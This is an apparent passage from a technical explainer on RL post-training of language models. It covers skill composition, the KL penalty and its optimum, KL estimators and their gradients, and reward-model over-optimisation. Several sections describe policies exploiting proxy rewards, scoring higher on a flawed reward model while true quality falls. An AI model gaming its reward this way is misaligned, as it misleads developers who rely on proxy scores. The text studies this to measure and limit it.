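Even if RL only makes a policy's existing steps more reliable, that selection among steps can amount to a new ability to solve whole problems. For example, if a problem takes eight steps and the policy gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 15,000 attempts and has about a 6.5% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024). If practice with RL on two-step problems, which the policy initially solves 9% of the time, raises its success rate per step to 90%, it will solve the eight-step problem on the first attempt 43% of the time.

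Several later experiments agree with Yuan and colleagues:

- Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. After RL it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped early on and then levelled off.
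- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. RL generalised to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures, but some lopsided structures stayed difficult.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46.4% to 73.7%, compared with RL on the separate problems. The measure was average accuracy, so the gain doesn't show that the longer chains had been out of reach.

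Other experiments found little or no composition of skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills usually brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem required two together. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied RL to chains of three to five problems in modular-style arithmetic. Although the model could do each part, RL helped only if the earlier SFT data had included chains of two. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* similarly found that, on a task Qwen3-8B could not do at all beforehand, SFT established the ability to combine skills and RL maintained it without extending it.

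These results conflict less than they seem to. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of the RL training, and Yuan and colleagues likewise found that practice on single skills was not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills helps less with combined tasks. In *Select and Improve*, the RL problems had at least three parts. A policy with no experience of chaining may have been unable to solve them even occasionally. Training on easier combinations first might have given it some successes to learn from, though *Select and Improve* interprets the result as showing that the SFT data must contain some composition.

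By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to when each side is right. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) separates the cases by whether the starting model can perform the necessary steps and whether it ever samples a complete solution. If it does both, RL mainly makes the solution more frequent. If it can perform the steps but almost never completes the solution, RL can go beyond sharpening, but only if training finds enough successes. If it also lacks a necessary step, a reward for the final answer is unlikely to help. The boundaries are gradual and none of these studies tested a frontier model, so they don't show how often the largest RL runs fall into each category.

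### How much information each method conveys

A reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit of information per answer. It conveys a full bit when the policy succeeds half the time, and less when the outcome is more predictable. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, each reward conveys about 0.011 bits, so the rewards for a group of 16 answers convey less than a fifth of a bit in total.

A demonstration supplies a target at every token. If the model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer contains 500 bits that the model could not have predicted. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that only some of these bits matter for the task. The rest concern wording, layout and other incidental details, and the SFT loss does not separate them from the useful bits. A reward, however, is correlated only with what affects success. The paper suggests that this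 is why RL works better than SFT when training can adjust only a handful of parameters.

This suggests using SFT for new facts and rewards for new habits. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits. One demonstration provides all of them, but a policy that guesses would be right only once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded. By contrast, a model may already sometimes reread its solution before giving the final answer. This habit takes few bits to specify, and thousands of prompts can each supply a little evidence that it helps. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend adding the SFT loss to RL when a model must memorise new knowledge. They also describe ReLIFT, which alternates RL with SFT on the hardest questions.

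The argument does not always hold, because a model often half knows a fact. If it names the right capital city 5% of the time, a group of 16 samples has a 56% chance of containing the right answer, and a reward can then teach it. SFT can supply a fact the model doesn't know, but Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned such facts slowly and recalled other facts less well afterwards.

Training can also produce large abilities from small amounts of information per answer. The result of a game of Go provides about one bit, yet AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Yuan and colleagues cite, learned from scratch to beat human experts. Good play follows from the rules, so a program can discover it by trial and error given enough games, but a telephone number can't be derived from anything the model has learned. It is therefore useful to distinguish what a model could work out or find by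 trying from what somebody has to tell it. Many habits and some facts belong to the first group. None of the studies above tests the prediction directly by trying to teach the same new facts with both methods.

### Human-preference rewards

The results on pass@k and composition all come from verifiable rewards. The sampling limit also applies to RLHF, but it is less severe there because a reward model scores on a continuous scale, so nearly every group contains some answers that score better than others. Training can reinforce many small improvements, each of which the policy samples along the way, until the policy produces a style of answer that it would almost never have produced at the start.

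RLHF receives limited information about what people want, even though its scores are continuous. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings of answers to roughly 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT carried at most about 610,000 bits. Scoring more of the policy's answers cannot add to that total, by the data-processing argument that Swamy and colleagues use.

It is unclear whether RLHF narrows the range of requests a model can handle, as RL with verifiable rewards often does. Pass@k needs a definition of a correct answer, which a request for a poem or for advice doesn't have. The nearest equivalent would be to ask people whether they prefer the best of many answers from the starting model or a single answer from the RLHF model. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes answers less varied. This is compatible with a narrower range, but a model can give less varied answers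 and still be able to handle every request.

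## How the KL penalty works

The sampling limit already keeps reward training near the model's existing answers, but developers usually add a deliberate restraint, the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a frozen reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to a pretrained language model, gave three reasons for the penalty. It favours varied answers, and it keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is valid. In the paper's story-writing tasks, it was also part of the goal. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

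### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = E over y from π [ r(y) ] − β × KL(π || π_ref)

The coefficient β is a price, the number of points of reward that one nat of divergence costs. To find the best policy, write both terms as one sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

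J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π || π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by β, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

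For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Only differences in reward matter, so the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores has no effect. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers. DPO solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The β log Z term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

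If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimum does too, however high the answer's reward. Real language models give every answer some probability, so a large enough lead in reward over the other answers can make even a very unlikely one likely. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million and all the others earn equal rewards. For its probability to rise to one half, e^(lead/β) must be about a million, which requires a lead of about 13.8β. That is almost 28 points at β = 2, but only 1.4 points at β = 0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns a 1.4-point lead to an answer that people prefer to another about 80% of the time. With a small β, the optimum can therefore be very different from the reference model.

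### Three answers at different values of β

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1, so the products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 1.69, gives probabilities of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
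|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

Because β appears in an exponent, halving it can have a small or a large effect. Going from 2 to 1 moves the optimum by a quarter of a nat, and going from 1 to 0.5 moves it by almost two nats. As β falls, B first gains probability at A's expense, then loses it to C. These are proxy rewards, so C may be worse than its score suggests.

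### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. At β = 1, the reward of 3 acts as evidence favouring C over A by a factor of 20, which raises C from 1% to 12%. A larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, gives the evidence less weight relative to the prior.

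Maximising J also means minimising KL(π || π*), the divergence from the policy to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. When a posterior is too complicated to calculate, they adjust a simpler distribution until it is as close to the posterior as possible.

Without the penalty, the ideal policy no longer depends on the prior and puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse does not depend on a faulty reward or poor exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, any probability on the second-best answer would still lower the objective. They cite reports that reward training made text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks.

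Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a full distribution over outputs, even if a user who asks for a translation wants only the best one. The distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and a model's single most probable output is often poor. The first reason seems stronger, because the second concerns the most probable output, which need not be the one with the highest reward.

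They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a divergence term degrades the text. In contrast, generative distributional control, which minimises a forward KL to a target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence term. But the two descriptions of RLHF share an objective and an optimum, so both lead to the same predictions about a training run.

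The Bayesian description is more useful for separating the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A model may perform poorly because the posterior was badly chosen or because the model approximates a good posterior badly, and these problems need different fixes. The description also shows that training is optional. For example, if the target is the reference model with all answers containing a certain word removed, one can sample from it exactly by sampling from the reference model until an answer doesn't contain the word.

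*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents built on models whose weights are not public. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel. A small separate network predicts the reward still to come, and at intervals the method drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones. With enough attempts, the results approximate samples from the posterior without any change to the underlying model. In tests on simulated shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, the method did better than prompting alone, and with enough computation it also outperformed agents trained with GRPO.

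### The optimum and unfinished training

The formula describes the policy that training would reach if the network could represent the posterior and had unlimited samples and training steps. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far real runs fall short of this optimum. They trained a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a known reward from a classifier of positive and negative reviews. To estimate the optimum, they drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^(r/β). After two million training samples, the length of their main runs, the trained policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Much longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences because estimating the optimum would have required too many samples.

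Limited sampling can leave the trained policy much further from the optimum. At β = 0.1, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model would get about half of the probability at the optimum if its reward were 1.4 points higher than that of the other answers, but a normal run would probably end without sampling it. The posterior describes the policy that maximises the objective, but we need a separate argument to show that training reaches it.

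Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't explain an earlier finding that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. Part of that pattern follows from the formula. If V is the variance of the reward over the reference model's answers, then for a large β the optimal policy's average reward is about V/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL is about V/(2β²), so the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL. But this compares finished runs with different values of β, while the earlier finding describes how reward and KL change during a single run.

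### Subtracting the penalty from the reward

Nobody can calculate the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token answers. Training programs instead estimate the divergence from the policy's samples, by taking each sampled token's log-probability under the policy and subtracting its log-probability under the reference model.

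Suppose that the policy generates three tokens to which it gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.625. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, and their sum, 0.47, is the log-ratio of the whole answer. Ziegler and colleagues subtract β times this quantity from the reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The third token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The total penalty for a single answer can therefore be negative, although the average over the policy's answers is always zero or more. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's RLHF Book course, practitioners watch this average during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

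The reward model's score is added at the end of the answer, but the KL penalty applies at every token. PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it, so a token that leads into a passage where the policy departs from the reference model also receives part of that passage's penalty.

The KL penalty is summed over tokens, so an answer twice as long, with the same average log-ratio per token, receives twice the penalty. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* that this affects what a reasoning model learns. An attempted solution may run to hundreds of tokens, while the decision to accept it or try again takes only a few. The summed penalty therefore restrains how the model writes solutions much more than how it decides whether to accept them, whereas the reward for a correct answer credits both equally. Their mathematics leaves out clipping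 and treats the decision as a single step, so it predicts a tendency rather than measuring an effect.

### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. After each batch, the program computes

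e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β needs 35 batches to double, so the rule corrects a steady drift and hardly reacts to one unusual batch.

Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over 24-token continuations. For summarisation, they kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for forum posts. A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of divergence, but how far the policy diverges depends on the training run. The adaptive rule adjusts β during the run to keep the divergence near its target.

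*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to DPO. For each pair of answers, its method estimates how the policy would behave under a slightly different β, then lowers, raises or keeps β for that pair. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

### Three estimators of the same divergence

The log-ratio is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares it with two alternatives. Let u = π_ref(y) / π(y) for an answer or token sampled from the policy. The three estimators are

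k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log-ratio itself. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but individual values are often negative even though the divergence never is. k2 is never negative and is usually less noisy, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. The average of u over the policy's samples is Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so adding u − 1 leaves the average unchanged. It also cancels much of the noise, and k3 is never negative because log u never exceeds u − 1.

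Schulman tested the three estimators on two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the means were 0.1 apart, the true divergence was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times that value, and those of k2 and k3 were 1.4 times it. The average of k2 was off by 0.2%. When the means were 1 apart, k2's average was off by 25%, and k3 was only slightly less noisy than k1. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2 in the second test, and k3 became a common choice.

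*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) also presents an estimator that reduces the noise. At each position in a sampled answer, it averages the log-ratio over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token.

### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

Schulman's post explains how to measure the divergence, but training has to reduce it, which requires its gradient. An estimator can go in the reward or in the loss. InstructGPT puts it in the reward, where it is just a number that lowers an answer's score. GRPO popularized putting the k3 estimator in the loss, where software differentiates the formula automatically.

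*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence does not generally give an estimate of its gradient. The divergence is an average over the policy's own answers. Changing the weights changes both the estimate's value for each answer and how often the policy gives that answer, and the full gradient is the sum of these two effects. Automatic differentiation of the loss captures only the change in value, while a penalty in the reward captures only the change in frequency.

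In the two-answer example from the explanation of KL divergence, the policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference model gives each 0.5, and the reverse KL is 0.37 nats. For this example, the last two columns of the table show how strongly each version of the penalty pulls the first answer's logit back towards the reference model. The correct pull is 0.20, and a negative number means the penalty pushes the policy further away.

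| Estimator | Value for first answer | Value for second answer | Average | Pull when in the reward | Pull when in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

In the loss, k1 adds noise to training but no penalty on average, because its gradient, ∇ log π(y), always averages to zero over the policy's own answers. In the reward, k1 gives exactly the right gradient on average, because the only term omitted there is the one that averages to zero.

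k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but it gives the correct gradient when used in the loss. Differentiating ½ (log u)² gives the log-ratio times the gradient of log π(y). Minimizing the loss therefore lowers the probability of answers that the policy produces more often than the reference model does, and raises the probability of those it produces less often. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results for all three estimators.

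When used in the loss, k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(reference || policy). This gradient comes entirely from the term u − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any number would leave the average estimate unchanged but would change the strength of the penalty in proportion.

The k3 estimator is worse when used in the reward. It gives a penalty of 2.39 to the second answer, which the policy gives too rarely, and only 0.14 to the first, which the policy gives too often. Training on this reward then makes the second answer even rarer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that using the same estimator in both places restores the correct gradient, and the two entries for k3 in the table add up to 0.20.

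### What a forward KL penalty changes

Either direction of KL divergence pulls the policy towards the reference model, and without a reward both have the same minimum. Once there is a reward to trade against, the optima differ. For the forward KL, Tang and Munos give the optimum

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the three answers above and β = 1, λ is about 3.016, and the probabilities are 0.23, 0.14 and 0.62. Under the intended penalty they were 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The forward KL makes abandoning A and B expensive but charges little for overusing C, which the reference model almost never gives. It also permits some probability on an answer that the reference model never gives at all.

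In a language model, k3 in the loss is applied token by token to text that the policy has written. It therefore does not penalise even the forward KL between complete answers, which would require text from the reference model. Token-by-token losses also leave out the effect of a token on what comes later. Suppose the policy agrees with the reference model after the opening word "Yes" but departs from it after "No". Part of the correct gradient makes "No" less likely because it leads to divergence. A loss that treats each position separately lacks that part, even if it uses k2 or an exact average over the vocabulary. With k1 in the reward, the summed penalties supply it.

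### Experiments since 2025

The choice of gradient matters more when the policy is further from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty, β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced nearly the same reward at each level of divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be almost equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL on the smaller model's answers, starting from a large divergence. Using k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while k2's gradient reduced it steadily. Gradients that took later tokens into account reduced it faster.

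Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both places while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

- With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β, as one would expect of a penalty that can push the wrong way.
- With k1 in the loss, some runs were stable and resembled training without a penalty, while others became unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suspect the added noise.
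- With k3 in the loss, training was stable.
- With k1 in the reward, training was stable and test scores were highest. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher than with k3 in the loss on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, in relative terms. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%.

The scores could differ because of the gradient's direction or because of the strength of the pull. The same β can produce pulls of different strengths, as in the two-answer example, and a smaller β gave better results in both stable setups, so a version that restrained the policy less would have scored higher for that reason alone. Comparing runs at the same divergence, rather than the same β, would separate the two explanations.

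The rare answers that make k3 pull so hard can also destabilise training. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the reference model gives it 50%, u is 500, and so is the weight on that token's gradient when the policy samples it. Under k2, the weight is the log-ratio, about 6.2 in size. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden gradient spikes and severe instability with k3, but smooth training with k2, in diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

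All of these gradients are derived for answers sampled from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that all the sampled estimators give biased gradients when the answers come from the old policy, though k2's bias is generally smaller. The standard correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's. This ratio is manageable for a single token, but the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the answer's ratio is about 21,000, and a few such answers would dominate the batch.

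Large training runs often generate answers and update the model at the same time, so the samples can be many updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005, without the full correction. Training was unstable when there was no penalty, and also when they used k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable when they used k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though neither gradient was exact.

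## What the KL penalty does about errors in the reward model

The formula for the optimum uses the reward model's scores whether or not they are correct. Suppose that in the example with three answers, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −2, but the proxy rewards are still 0, 1 and 3, so the reward model badly overrates C. Such an error is easy to miss because the reference model gives C only 1% of the time, so C would rarely appear among the compared answers.

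| Policy | Probability of C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.59 | 2.07 | −0.86 |
| Optimum with no penalty | 1 | 3 | −2 |

At β = 2 the policy is better than the reference model, because most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, where the reward model is right. At β = 1 the growing share of C has cancelled that gain, and at β = 0.5 the policy is worse than the reference model. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, so a developer who sees only the proxy reward would not notice the decline.

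Correcting the reward would help much more than tuning β. With this proxy, no value of β raises the average true reward above 0.32. If C's score were corrected to −2, the optimum at β = 1 would have an average true reward of 0.53 and a KL of 0.13 nats. The penalty depends on the two models' probabilities and not on the quality of the answers, so it restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

### Measuring over-optimisation

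Tracing this curve for a real model requires measuring true quality many times during training, which would be expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then took GPT-3 policies that had already gone through SFT, optimised them against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score along the way.

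For best-of-n, the KL from the starting model depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 answers costs 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 costs 10. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats and return to its starting level by 16. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning would peak at about 20 nats and return to its starting level by about 150.

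Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to those results afterwards. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they expect it to fail close to the starting model.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but the gold reward of both peaked at nearly the same KL.

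Gao and colleagues discuss four ways a proxy can mislead and mainly use two of them to explain their curves. If the proxy's error were independent random noise, optimisation would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward on average. Such noise would shrink the gains but never turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

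Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. KL is therefore a reasonable measure of how far one method has optimized, but a poor one for comparing methods.

One of the paper's examples also shows a weakness in the design. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score and a lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The curves therefore measure disagreement between two fallible reward models. They do not show errors that the two models share, or differences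 between the gold model and what people actually want.

### The penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one set, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty. Adding the penalty therefore had about the same effect as stopping an unpenalised run earlier.

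The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This is expected in theory, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL from the reference model. But gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger in the penalised runs. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it at only one model size.

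Gao and colleagues add that PPO's own limit on each update indirectly slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting model. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they say they do not know why.

If the early-stopping result holds generally, the penalty's advantage over early stopping is convenience. A run that settles at a moderate distance from the reference model is easier to manage than one that somebody has to stop at the right moment. The penalty also needs no new human judgements, only the reference model's probabilities for answers the policy has already generated. But to choose β well, a developer needs to know roughly where the true reward peaks, just as they would for early stopping.

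The peak moves only if the proxy improves. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and fitting a new reward model several times during training. Covering the distance d in k equal rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold reward, where β is again the fitted coefficient. With the made-up coefficients above, four rounds would more than double the reward at 20 nats. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up.

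### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They tried seven values of β for each method and size. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones in the data set.

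As the KL from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak constraint did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline did not come from repeating the same examples. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. The largest did so less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so these data are not evidence for one shape over the other.

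The cause differs from that in RLHF. DPO's loss leaves the probabilities of answers outside the data largely undetermined, a weakness Song and colleagues identified with their example of an answer nobody had judged. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small artificial task in which the training data contained a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

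The decline did not show in the usual training statistics. Within each model size, how accurately a policy's implied reward predicted human choices had no clear relation to the quality of its summaries. Correcting for length changed the win rate that the model reached at each KL but did not remove the decline.

### A measurement from 2026

Over-optimisation also appears with newer models and algorithms. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against a proxy reward model and scored it with a larger "gold" reward model that took no part in training. The two reward models agreed on about 86% of comparisons. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The table shows where each method's gold reward peaked, averaged over five random seeds. Rewards are measured as improvements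 over the starting model.

| Method | Gold reward at its peak | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case reward (DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret (DRRO) | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The last two methods assume that the true reward may differ from the proxy by a limited amount. DRO trains the policy against the reward within that limit that gives the policy its lowest score. DRRO, which Wang and colleagues propose, uses the reward that leaves the policy furthest behind the best alternative. In practice, DRRO adds a bonus to answers that have a high proxy reward but that the policy rarely gives, so the policy spreads its probability over several promising answers instead of relying on one. The bonus grows with the KL from the starting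 model, so here the KL measures how far to distrust the proxy rather than acting as a penalty.

These results come from one small model and from the inventors of the winning method, with no indication of how a KL penalty would have compared. They show that changing the reward can raise the peak, which the penalty did not do in Gao and colleagues' runs. But trying to make the reward more reliable can also lower the peak. DRO, averaging reward models and three other countermeasures all peaked below plain PPO.

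### When a small KL limits the damage

The best argument for the penalty is that, under some conditions, staying close to the reference model limits the harm that reward errors can do. Let h(y) be the error on an answer, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality that holds for every λ > 0:

average of h over the policy's answers ≤ (1/λ) × [ KL(policy || reference) + log(average of e^(λh) over the reference model's answers) ]

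The second term depends only on the reference model, so it stays fixed as the policy trains. If the errors on the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best λ makes the right-hand side equal to σ × √(2 × KL). At a KL of half a nat, the reward model overrates the policy's answers by at most one standard deviation on average. At the 27 nats where PPO peaked in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the bound is more than seven standard deviations. The guarantee still holds, but it is weak at the distances that training often covers.

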